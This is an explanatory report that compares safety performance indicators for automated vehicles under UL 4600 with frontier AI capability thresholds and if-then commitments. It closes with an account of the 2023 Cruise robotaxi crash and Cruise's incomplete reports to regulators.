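# Automated driving safety indicators as a template for frontier AI risk indicators

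## Indicators, thresholds and safety cases

A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to one claim in the argument that a system is safe. If the measurement crosses the threshold, that counts against the claim, and the developer has to respond. Companies that build automated driving systems, the hardware and software that do all the driving in a robotaxi, use these indicators to keep testing a vehicle's safety after it is on the road. Frontier AI developers, the companies behind the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which they promise stronger safeguards.

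Both devices tie a finding to a consequence, so driving indicators might serve as a template for AI ones, depending on what makes them work. Driving indicators work partly because of methods that any industry could copy, such as naming the claim at stake and writing down the threshold in advance. But they also depend on vehicles crashing often enough for people to count the crashes, and frontier AI has no comparable record of harm.

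### A small safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Its claims are statements that can be true or false and that support this conclusion. The engineer Philip Koopman (2021) gives a small example in *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021*, starting from the claim that the vehicle avoids pedestrians. This claim rests on three narrower ones: the vehicle detects pedestrians, it steers around those it detects, and it stops if it cannot steer around them. Each needs its own evidence from tests, simulations or analysis.

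A real safety case has the same structure but is far larger. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a tree, with the overall claim of safety at the root and the evidence at the tips. Claims near the tips fail more often than claims near the root, but their failure matters less because other safety mechanisms usually stop a small fault from becoming a crash. The whole argument can fail because the evidence is weak, because the narrower claims do not add up to the broad one, or because the world changes after the engineers have finished. In the pedestrian example, the three narrower claims do not add up to the broad one, because none of them covers a person who steps out from behind a parked van, which may leave the car no room to steer and no time to stop.

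Indicators track whether the claims in a safety case hold while the vehicle is in use. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires them. Koopman's examples include how often a vehicle enters the buffer zone around a pedestrian, to check the claim that it avoids pedestrians, and how often its sensors miss an object, to check the claim about detection.

As Ratiu and colleagues explain, a crossed threshold means that the claim has failed, but a claim can also fail while its indicator stays within bounds. A vehicle might keep out of every buffer zone for a month and still be unable to detect a wheelchair user at dusk, because none crossed its path. A good reading is therefore weak evidence of safety, and how weak depends on the situations the vehicle has encountered.

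### Leading and lagging indicators

A lagging indicator measures harm that has already happened. The simplest one in driving is the death rate. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all at the robotaxi company Waymo, report in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that the United States had 39,345 traffic deaths over 3.3 trillion miles in 2024, or 1.20 per 100 million miles. In 1976 the rate was 3.35.

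Deaths per mile are widely accepted as relevant to safety, but they take a long time to become informative. If a new fleet were exactly as dangerous as average American traffic, and each death were an independent event, the fleet would have about a 30% chance of covering 100 million miles without a death. That chance would fall to 5% only at around 250 million miles, when a record of no deaths would start to be meaningful evidence that the fleet was safer than average. A developer that relied on deaths alone would learn whether its vehicles were safer than human drivers long after it had put them on the road. Less severe crashes are more common and shorten the wait, though calculating any crash rate still requires counting miles as well as crashes.

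Leading indicators are meant to give warning before harm occurs. RAND's 2018 framework for automated vehicles describes leading measures as proxies, meaning driving behaviours that correlate with safety outcomes and happen more often than crashes. One example is hard braking. In *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk*, Arora and Li (2026) counted how often cars decelerated by more than 3 m/s², which they treated as a sign of an evasive manoeuvre, and compared the counts with ten years of public crash records from California and Virginia. Hard braking occurred on 18 times as many road segments as reported crashes did. Segments with more hard braking also had more crashes, after controlling for traffic volume, road type, slope and other factors. One freeway merge in California had about 70 times the state's average freeway rate of hard braking, and it had averaged a crash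 every six weeks for a decade.

The study shows how people come to trust a leading indicator, though it concerns stretches of road rather than whether a particular driver, human or automated, is dangerous. Arora and Li could vouch for hard braking because they had a decade of crashes to check it against. For automated vehicles, that check had barely begun when Perren, Reed and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, advised Britain's Department for Transport and called for both leading and lagging indicators. Leading indicators yield much more data, but Perren and colleagues warned that nobody had yet established how well they track risk, and that nobody could do so before the vehicles were in use.

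Developers can also game a proxy. RAND says a measure should be valid, feasible, reliable and hard to manipulate, and hard braking could fail the last criterion. A developer could lower its count of hard-braking events by programming the car to brake more gently, even though this would make a collision more likely.

### Capability thresholds and if-then commitments

A frontier AI safety policy sets out how a company will test its models for severe risks and respond to the results. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Most of these policies centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which stronger safeguards are called for. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, collects the wordings. For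 example, a model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 would have given them. OpenAI's policy requires such a model to have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before the company deploys it.

METR introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic was the first company to adopt it. METR's *Published company policies* dates version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to September of that year. Governments took up the approach at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories agreed to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would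 be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold. Under the commitments, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop these ideas in 2023, generalized them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An if-then commitment is a promise to have specified safeguards in place if a model reaches a given capability, and to delay deployment or development if they are not ready. Karnofsky's main example of such a capability, which he calls a tripwire, is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer of such a model must deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail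 to get that advice from it. The developer must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who obtains them may be able to undo its training to refuse dangerous requests.

Part of the appeal is political. People who expect dangerous models soon can sign the same commitment as people who expect them late or never, because the sceptics believe it will require little of them beyond paying for the tests.

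It is hard to test whether a model has reached the tripwire. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would give novices a model and basic equipment, ask them to build and release the weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Developers can approximate it with harmless laboratory tasks, but these are slow and expensive, and in 2024 they mostly used cheaper tests, such as biology and chemistry questions that are much easier than the real task. A model that does badly on these questions is probably a long way from the tripwire, although the result can mislead if better prompting or extra tools would have brought out more ability. Good results are much weaker evidence that the model has reached it, because answering questions is not the same as guiding someone through months of work, and the model may have seen similar questions in training. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer,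 so that the safeguards come into force when tests suggest that the tripwire is near.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts twelve developers that have published such policies. Besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, they are Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development in eight. Four companies have joined the sixteen that originally signed at Seoul, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories with no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. The policies are no longer purely voluntary. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories for measurable risk tiers, and California requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

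Companies also rewrite these documents, as Anthropic did on a large scale in February 2026. Zhu traced commitments from each version to the next and found 306 that had changed in substance. In 75% of those cases, the company had weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Leaving out any single developer keeps that share between 67% and 78%, but language models did much of the coding and only Zhu checked it by hand. A panel of reviewers for the Future of Life Institute also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development near stated danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk, so Zhu's line-by-line comparison is the better evidence.

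Others have already drawn on older safety fields. In *What the AI safety movement can learn from the self-driving industry* (2024), the journalist Timothy B. Lee argued that a productive safety debate has to get specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve policies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall is not due to unsolved science.

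### Six questions for any indicator

A crash rate and a model's score on a biology test have little in common on the surface. Six questions make them comparable.

1. What does the developer measure? A single collision is an event. It becomes an indicator, in the usage of Perren and colleagues, once somebody turns it into a rate, such as collisions per million miles. AI developers mostly have test scores, and a score has no natural equivalent of the mile.

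2. Which statement does the measurement bear on? A driving indicator points to a named claim in a safety case. AI thresholds vary. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compare two thresholds for cyberattacks. OpenAI's describes what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's turns on how much additional harm to expect, so the same model could cross OpenAI's and not Google DeepMind's.

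3. Who set the threshold? Under the British scheme that Perren and colleagues propose, the regulator would develop the safety targets, an approval authority would answer for them, and manufacturers would have a consulting role. AI companies choose their own thresholds, and Anterola and colleagues find that they do so ad hoc, with limited justification.

4. What happens when the measurement crosses the threshold? Ratiu and colleagues describe a range of responses in driving, from lower speeds to grounding the fleet. An if-then commitment names its response in advance, which is a strength, provided that the company does not rewrite the commitment before the day comes.

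5. Who checks? In the British proposal manufacturers calculate the indicators and the regulator compares them with human driving. AI companies often rely on private tests of their own, and Anterola and colleagues point out that outsiders then struggle to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

6. What later evidence shows whether the indicator was a good one? Ratiu and colleagues propose watching for losses that no lower-level indicator foreshadowed. If a car hits a pedestrian and every reading beforehand was normal, the developer was measuring the wrong things or had drawn the line in the wrong place. The test works because crashes are visible and, across a large enough fleet, not very rare. The harms behind AI thresholds are meant never to happen even once, and a year without a biological attack is what one would expect from a well-placed threshold, from a badly placed one, and from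 a model that was never dangerous.

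## Safety performance indicators in the UL 4600 standard

UL 4600, the standard that requires these indicators, dates from April 2020. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American standards body, began work on it after an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. It was the car industry's first standard specifically for fully autonomous vehicles. Koopman, its lead technical contributor, told Mobility Engineering Technology, "We're standardizing the safety case" (*Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*). A developer may use whatever sensors and software it likes, but it has to follow the standard's rules in explaining why the vehicle is safe. Much of the 281-page first edition lists things to consider, including details such as lightning strikes and black tyre tread on a freshly paved black road. An independent assessor, who may be an employee of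 the developer, reviews the safety case.

The third edition extended the standard to trucks, as UL Standards & Engagement reported in *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Gatik, which runs autonomous trucks for companies such as Walmart, bases its safety case on UL 4600.

Under UL 4600, developers choose their own safety thresholds, much as AI companies do, and the standard governs how those thresholds fit into the safety case. UL states that the standard sets no pass/fail criteria or acceptable level of risk.

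### The definition

UL 4600 originally described safety performance indicators as performance metrics specifically related to safety. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) found this too loose, because people could apply the label to almost any measure of a vehicle's quality. Smooth cornering, for example, matters to passengers but may have little to do with crashes. UL 4600 now uses the paper's narrower definition, in which an indicator is a metric, supported by evidence, that a developer compares with a threshold to test a claim in a safety case.

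The metric is usually a rate, such as incidents per million kilometres. It can also measure things other than driving, such as maintenance mistakes per thousand repairs or serious defects per thousand lines of code, because a safety case includes claims about how the company builds and services its vehicles.

"Supported by evidence" means that the values come from measurement. If an engineer calculates that a camera should miss one pedestrian in a million, that calculation is part of the design argument, and only a count of actual misses can show whether it was right.

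A metric also needs a threshold. Koopman and Kane give the example of a camera with a false negative rate of 1%, meaning that it misses 1% of the objects it should detect. Whether this is good enough depends on what the other sensors detect and where the vehicle drives. The developer has to work out what rate is acceptable and set it as the threshold, so that comparing the metric with the threshold gives a true or false result. The indicator is violated when the result is false.

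Finally, the indicator must be tied to a claim in the safety case. UL 4600 treats the safety case as containing everything related to safety, so a metric unrelated to any of its claims is an ordinary performance metric, even if the company finds it useful.

A violation shows that the claim is false, but the absence of a violation does not prove it true, because an indicator detects only some of the ways in which the claim could be false. Ratiu and colleagues call such an indicator an under-specified estimate of the claim's negation.

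It is less clear whether a good reading should count as support for a claim. Koopman and Kane say that it should. But many safety cases are written in words, without probabilities, and have no way to record partial support. Herd and Heinemann (2026) write in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* that an indicator in such a case can only refute a claim or leave it unchanged. A year of good readings then has the same formal effect as a day of them, unless experts periodically review the record and decide that it supports the claim.

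### A worked example

Koopman suggests tracking how often vehicles enter the buffer zone around a pedestrian. The numbers here are illustrative and do not describe a real fleet.

Suppose the safety case claims that the vehicles keep a safe distance from pedestrians. The metric is the number of buffer-zone entries per thousand miles, totalled across the fleet each month, and the threshold is 0.5. One month's readings look like this:

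| Period | Miles driven | Buffer-zone entries | Entries per thousand miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 50,000 | 19 | 0.38 |
| Week 2 | 50,000 | 22 | 0.44 |
| Week 3 | 50,000 | 21 | 0.42 |
| Week 4 | 50,000 | 48 | 0.96 |
| Month | 200,000 | 110 | 0.55 |

The monthly rate is above 0.5, so the indicator is violated and the developer must treat the claim as false, even though no vehicle has hit anyone. The threshold allows for 100 entries over 200,000 miles, so no single entry was enough to cause the violation. Koopman and Kane make the same point about rarer events. If a safety case budgets for one incident of some kind per 100 million kilometres, one such incident does not refute it. The developer must check the whole fleet's history to see whether this was the budgeted incident or part of a trend.

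The monthly total is only weak evidence that the fleet has a problem. If the true rate were exactly 0.5 and entries were independent, about 17% of months would still have 110 entries or more by chance. Week 4 is much stronger evidence, since under the same assumptions fewer than one week in 10,000 would have 48 or more entries. Something probably changed that week, perhaps the software or the streets the vehicles drove on. The true-or-false verdict gives the developer a reason to investigate, and week 4 is a good place to start.

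If week 4 had resembled the first three weeks, the indicator would not have been violated, but the claim could still have been false. A vehicle that fails to detect a pedestrian does not record entering the pedestrian's buffer zone, so the most dangerous passes go uncounted unless another sensor or a later review catches the mistake.

Using miles as the denominator can also be misleading. If the fleet also drove 50,000 motorway miles that month and met no pedestrians there, the 110 entries would be spread over 250,000 miles. The rate would fall to 0.44, below the threshold, although pedestrians in the city were in as much danger as before. A rate per pedestrian encountered would avoid this problem, but it would still leave out pedestrians the vehicle never detected.

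Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, describe the same difficulty with a pedestrian on a crossing. The safety engineers would like to monitor the probability that the vehicle fails to detect the pedestrian, but nobody can measure this directly while the vehicle is driving. The specialists who build the perception software may have to offer substitutes. They can run several versions of the perception model and measure how much the outputs differ, or track conditions known to affect perception, such as weather, time of day and speed. Using model disagreement makes the indicator measurable but adds another assumption, that the outputs differ when the models are wrong. This assumption fails if all the models miss the same pedestrian.

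### From a violation to a response

UL 4600 requires developers to define indicators, collect the data, analyse violations and respond to them. Ratiu and colleagues, who work at Volkswagen companies and German universities, set out what must go right at each stage.

A developer needs enough lagging indicators to capture every incident, loss and near miss of the whole vehicle, and enough leading indicators to predict losses in time to act. Together, the indicators should cover all the important parts of the safety case, though a real safety case has too many claims for each to have its own indicator. UL 4600 requires developers to record which version of a component each set of data came from, and to consider whether a software update calls for different indicators. Without the version records, a developer looking at week 4 could not easily tell whether the extra entries came from vehicles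 with new software.

Collecting the data means specifying what triggers a record and making sure the vehicle stores and transmits it reliably. Analysts then look for the root cause of each violation, for trends, and for correlations with other data that might suggest better indicators. They should revise the estimated risk when a lagging indicator is violated, and ask what losses might follow and how soon when a leading indicator is violated.

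This work can be continuous. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which BMW's Personal Pilot L3 system follows, gives the example of a dedicated team that analyses every minimal-risk manoeuvre in the customer fleet around the clock. In such a manoeuvre, the vehicle brings itself to a safe state, typically a stop, because it cannot carry on normally. A single manoeuvre may be what the designers intended, but frequent ones suggest that the vehicle keeps getting into situations it cannot handle.

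The response can change how the fleet operates, and here Ratiu and colleagues describe a ladder of restrictions that depends on how much the risk has risen:

- The mildest step is to increase safety margins, for instance by lowering the vehicles' speed.
- A stronger one is to shrink the area or conditions in which they may drive, for instance by fencing off certain streets on the digital map.
- In an extreme case, the developer grounds the fleet.

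The developer may also service the vehicles more often. It must fix the underlying problem with new software or different training data for the machine-learning components. It must also correct the safety case, which contained a false claim, and add or change indicators so that it notices such problems sooner.

Many of these responses happen at headquarters. Koopman and Kane distinguish an indicator from a safety monitor, which is an on-board check that might make a vehicle stop. Some violations trigger both, but others show up only in fleet-wide records, long after the trips have ended, and no individual vehicle could have done anything about them.

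How fast the developer must respond depends on fleet size as well as risk. If one in 2,000 buffer-zone entries ends in a collision, the example fleet would have a collision about every 42 weeks on average at the week 4 rate of 48 entries a week. A fleet twenty times as large with the same fault would have one about every two weeks. A month-long investigation might be adequate for the small fleet but much too slow for the large one.

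### Checking leading indicators against crashes

Ratiu and colleagues cite note 16.2.2.6.2 of UL 4600, which makes it unacceptable to rely solely on lagging indicators, such as crash counts, so developers must also have leading indicators.

Prompt 6.5.1.3 covers how to check those predictions. Developers should use leading metrics to estimate how much risk remains once their safety measures are in place, then compare the estimates with the lagging results and keep recalibrating. The standard grades its prompts by how binding they are, and this one is "highly recommended", which is weaker than "mandatory" or "required". Developers must use leading indicators, but they are not obliged to check them in this way.

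Suppose the example fleet has recorded 6,000 buffer-zone entries. The safety case assumes that one in 2,000 entries ends in a collision, so the developer should expect three collisions. If it counts nine, each entry is about three times as dangerous as assumed. To keep the collision risk at the intended level, the developer would have to recalibrate by lowering the threshold from 0.5 entries per thousand miles to about 0.17.

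At 0.5 entries per thousand miles, 6,000 entries would take 12 million miles of driving, which the example fleet would need more than four years to cover. Over that time, the developer would probably change the software often enough that the early miles might be an unreliable guide to the later ones. A large fleet would cover the distance sooner, but it would also expose more people to the risk from a badly placed threshold in the meantime.

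### Where the argument can fail

UL 4600 and the literature around it contain many examples of indicators. Ratiu and colleagues observe that why these should make a vehicle safer often goes unstated, so they wrote the reasoning out as a safety argument. Its main claim is that using indicators keeps the safety case valid throughout the vehicle's life. This rests on three narrower claims: the developer has defined a sufficient set of indicators, it collects and analyses violations in time, and it responds to them adequately.

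They then tested the argument by writing eleven "challenge claims", each of which would undermine part of it if true. Several concern gaps in coverage. Roads are so varied and the software so complex that perhaps no set of indicators could catch every failure of the safety case. Individual indicators may miss too many failures of the claims they monitor, and nobody can guarantee in advance that leading indicators will predict well enough.

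Even when a leading indicator gives a real warning, the engineers may have too little time to act on it or may fail to find the cause. The response may come too late, or a restriction on driving may be too mild to prevent a loss. The new indicators that the developer adds after a failure may also be no better at predicting the next one.

Ratiu and colleagues leave some claims unchallenged, including the claim about how reliably the vehicle collects violations, which they consider less uncertain. This seems optimistic for the buffer-zone indicator, because a vehicle cannot record a pedestrian it did not detect.

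Nobody can rule out most of these challenges beforehand, so Ratiu and colleagues propose looking for evidence of them while the fleet is running. They suggest eight meta-indicators, which monitor how well the indicators and the people using them perform.

| What the developer observes | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| A loss occurs, and no lower-level indicator was violated beforehand | The indicators gave no early warning |
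| An indicator on a broad claim is violated, and none on the narrower claims beneath it | The lower-level indicators predict too little, and the developer needs more of them |
| The same indicator is violated again before analysts have finished with the last violation | The safety team is saturated, and the fleet needs immediate precautions |
| Analysts cannot find a conclusive cause for a violation | The vehicle needs better diagnostics |
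| Low-level violations continue, and extra data and correlations do not explain them | The analysis is missing a change in the vehicle or a weakness in the indicators |
| An indicator is violated again after the developer has responded | The response was ineffective |
| Violations on broad claims still come as a surprise after the developer has revised the indicators | The revision did not improve prediction |
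| Violations continue after the developer has restricted driving | The restrictions must be tighter, and the developer may have to ground the fleet |

The meta-indicator for unforeseen losses is a lagging indicator, because it can only reveal a problem after a loss has happened. The meta-indicators for saturated analysts, unexplained violations and failed responses depend on how the company handles warnings, so a developer could calculate them without any crashes. This makes them more promising for a field with little or no record of harm, provided that the field has indicators that are sometimes violated.

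Ratiu and colleagues do not say how many unforeseen losses or unexplained violations would be too many. Under Koopman and Kane's definition, a meta-indicator without a threshold is only a metric. A developer could set the threshold at zero, which is reasonable for unforeseen losses but would be hard to sustain for unexplained violations.

Ratiu and colleagues analyzed an argument but did not apply the meta-indicators to a fleet. They call the work an initial step and leave validation for later. Their analysis shows where a system of indicators could fail, but not how often real systems do.

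### From measurements to a level of risk

A violated indicator shows which claim has failed, but not how much more dangerous the system has become. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) of NASA's Ames Research Center try to quantify that increase in risk. They are concerned with what aviation calls practical drift, in which operators relax one precaution to save time, nothing bad happens, and they relax another. The system seems as safe as ever because there has been no accident, while the risk rises above the level originally approved.

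Denney and Pai use the example of an aircraft that taxis by itself. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from optical sensor data, and a controller uses the estimate to follow the runway's centreline. The hazard is that the aircraft strays too far from the line and could run off the side of the runway. Denney and Pai map the ways this could happen on a bow tie diagram. The left side shows initiating causes, including a faulty controller and centreline markings that the sensors cannot detect. The hazard is in the middle, and the accident is on the right. Barriers are placed between them, such as switching off the neural network when it goes wrong, or emergency braking. Each barrier has an integrity, which is the probability that it works when needed.

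The model calculates the probability of the accident from the probability of each cause and the integrity of each barrier. Measurements then update these inputs. All figures in the following calculation are illustrative.

1. Before deployment, engineers test the barrier that switches off the neural network 32 times, at low speed on a wet runway at dusk. It fails 8 times, so its estimated integrity is 24/32, or 0.75. Denney and Pai represent this as a beta distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a probability, with parameters 24 and 8.

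2. They set a threshold that would confirm this performance or better, allowing at most 2 failures in 10 taxi operations.

3. To get more aircraft through the runway, the operators let the aircraft stray further before the barrier acts. Over the next 10 operations it fails 4 times by the original standard. The indicator is violated.

4. Adding the new results to the old gives 30 successes in 42, and the estimated integrity falls to about 0.714.

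5. The 4 failures also imply that the markings were obscured at least 4 times, which raises the estimated probability of obscured markings from 0.05 to about 0.067.

6. With both changes in the model, the probability of running off the runway rises from about 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. The ratio of the new risk to the old is 1.49.

The risk stays in the same broad category, "low", so an operator who looked only at categories might conclude that the change was acceptable. When the operators also delay emergency braking, the probability of an accident rises to about 24 in 100,000, fifteen times the original level. This breaches the safety target even if no aircraft has yet left the runway.

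In step 3, the operators have changed when the barrier acts, but the developer still counts failures against the original requirement, as Denney and Pai insist. If the definition of failure changed with the practice, the count would stay low and the data would not show the drift. Any organization that revises its own safety limits could adopt this rule, even if it doesn't work on aircraft or cars.

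The result also depends heavily on the model. The barrier's estimated failure rate rises by only about 14%, from 0.25 to 0.286, while obscured markings become a third more likely. Most of the increase in risk in step 6 therefore comes from the markings, although the operators changed the barrier, not the markings.

The count of successes is also questionable. Denney and Pai count the other 6 operations as successes for the barrier, but when they update the probability of obscured markings, they count the same 6 as operations in which the markings were visible. If the markings were visible, the barrier may not have been needed. Counting only the 4 occasions when it was needed would lower its integrity to 24/36, or about 0.67, and make the accident more likely than they calculate.

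Small samples also cause false alarms. A barrier that kept its tested integrity of exactly 0.75 would fail more than twice in 10 operations, and so violate its indicator, about 47% of the time. Denney and Pai deliberately chose a demanding threshold, which is better suited to prompting a review than to grounding a fleet.

They acknowledge that people may doubt any calculated probability for a very rare event. Part of their answer is to monitor the ratio of the current risk to the approved risk, especially whether it keeps rising. If the model is wrong by a constant factor, the error cancels out in the ratio. But the ratio still misses any cause of accidents that the model leaves out.

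Their method gives each operation the same weight as each test, which works when there are 32 tests. Herd and Heinemann start from a case with far more data, a detector for traffic cones at roadworks that had found 2,334 cones in testing and missed 106. They express confidence in a claim as belief, disbelief and uncertainty, three numbers that add up to one. Taken at face value, the test results give a belief of about 0.956 that the claim about the detector's performance holds. Their indicator then checks the detector in batches of ten video frames, and a frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half the cones within range. If 3 frames in a batch were violations and the developer simply added them to the test results, belief would drop only to about 0.955, even though this would be a serious lapse on the road.

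Herd and Heinemann therefore add a penalty for violations, which keeps a good record from obscuring new violations while still giving it some formal weight. A batch without violations raises belief a little and reduces uncertainty, as ordinary counting would. When a batch contains violations, the method also moves some belief to disbelief, in proportion to their number. In their simulations, belief fell as soon as the detector missed several partly hidden cones, and it then rose again slowly.

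The drawback is that the result is no longer a probability in the usual sense, because the size of the drop reflects a decision about how strongly to react. The indicator also relied on the simulator for the true position of every cone, which would not be available to a vehicle on a real road.

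## The Cruise crash and the robotaxi safety record

Robotaxis have now driven enough miles for these ideas to be tested. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran over a woman in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. Investigators reconstructed the crash to within fractions of a second, so it is fairly clear which safety claim was false. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is enough to compare their rates of several kinds of crash with those of human drivers, but not yet their rate of deaths.

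### The crash

Cruise (2024) submitted two reports on the crash to California's utilities regulator, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combines the reports' timelines and advises readers to assume that both show Cruise in the best possible light.

The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan waited side by side at a red light. After the light turned green and both set off, a woman began to cross the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane first. Its software predicted that she would be out of the lane before the car arrived, so the car kept accelerating, gaining 8 mph in the 2.6 seconds she was there. Oncoming traffic then forced her to stop in front of the Nissan. The Cruise software was tracking her and the Nissan on paths that would meet, but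 it did not account for a possible collision between them. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, and its driver later fled.

About two seconds after that, she landed in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. The car had barely begun to slow down when it hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. Koopman, citing calculations in the same report, writes that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have avoided contact. A car braking hard (0.8 g) from 18.6 mph needs about 14 feet to stop, which would have left roughly a quarter of a second to react, far too little for a person but perhaps enough for a computer.

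The car's front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it pulled forward with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. Her body resisted the motion and made a wheel spin, and the mismatch between wheel speeds triggered a fault response that stopped the car 8.8 seconds after the impact. Without that response, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. A side camera had her legs in view the whole time, but the software never recognised that a person was there.

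The second movement followed from how Cruise had designed the car to respond to collisions. After a frontal impact with a person, the car was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay where it was, but after a side impact it was supposed to pull over to the outermost lane. The software used the object's last tracked position to tell the two apart. But the woman was so close to the car that the lidar, its laser sensors, could detect only her raised leg. The software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, and the car pulled over.

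### The claim that failed

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The car behaved as designed, but the design was wrong for this situation.

In a safety case, the crash would have disproved the claim that after hitting someone, a car will not injure them further by moving. That claim depends on a narrower one, that the car can detect where it was hit, which was false for a person low on the ground in front of it. A developer could have monitored the narrower claim by using video to count how often the software misidentified which side of the car was hit. Harmless bumps would have supplied some of the data, although few would have resembled this crash.

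Stalled Cruise cars had drawn much public criticism for blocking traffic in San Francisco, and Koopman suggests this could have encouraged a design that cleared the lane quickly after a collision. If so, a measure of how long cars block the road would have improved while people in collisions became less safe. Koopman thinks the car should wait briefly for a remote operator before moving. Cruise's operators connected within five seconds, but by then the car was already dragging the pedestrian.

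### What Cruise told officials

One remote operator later described seeing the woman on the bonnet and hearing the bumps. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood. Cruise still graded the crash as minor at first, and its crisis team did not hear about the dragging until an engineer told them at 3:45 the next morning. By the time Cruise met regulators later that day, more than 100 employees had been in meetings or message channels where colleagues discussed the dragging.

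Cruise's staff planned to show a video and answer questions. At their meeting with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, technical problems kept the part showing the dragging from playing, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. NHTSA's one-day crash report required a description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise left the dragging out of both that report and the ten-day report that followed, although it had sent NHTSA the full video on the first afternoon.

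The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had a similar meeting with Cruise. According to the suspension order (California DMV, 2023), the video the DMV saw ended when the car first stopped, and the DMV learned of the second movement from another agency. Most of the Cruise employees present said Cruise had played the whole video. A search of the presenter's computer was inconclusive.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and bad judgement, and found no evidence that employees had set out to mislead regulators. But in November 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company had accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation. Crash statistics depend on such reports, and anyone using Cruise's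 first one would have counted the collision correctly but missed the failure that mattered most to the safety case.

### Who could act

Cruise had the first opportunity to respond to the crash and could have grounded its fleet, the most severe of the graduated responses that Ratiu and colleagues describe. According to Koopman, its chief executive kept the cars running, arguing that the crash was an "extremely rare event" and that the overall safety record was good. A threshold set in advance would have made that argument harder to use, because the company would have decided how to respond before the crisis.

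The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, about three weeks after the crash. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) explains that the department can suspend permits immediately when it sees an unreasonable risk to the public, and for as long as it thinks necessary. The department acted mainly because Cruise's vehicles might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved, and because Cruise had withheld information needed to judge this. It did not have to show that Cruise crashed more often than human drivers. Cruise had to satisfy the department that it had fixed the problems before the suspension could end, and asking for a hearing would not have lifted it in the meantime.

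Federal powers are weaker. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA has only a recall authority that *A Blueprint for Improving Automated Driving System Safety* (D'Agostino, Michael and colleagues, 2024) describes as limited and reactive. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) explains that the agency looks for a specific defect or behaviour that it can connect to a pattern of harm. It has not traditionally asked whether a vehicle is safer overall than a human driver. After NHTSA opened an investigation, Cruise recalled all 950 of its driving systems and wrote a software update that would have kept the car still after the October collision.

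Losing its permits damaged Cruise far more than the fines did. It paused driverless operations everywhere, its chief executive resigned, and it cut 24% of its staff. Cruise paid $500,000 under its agreement with prosecutors. NHTSA fined it $1.5 million, according to KSFO, and the state utilities commission fined it $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

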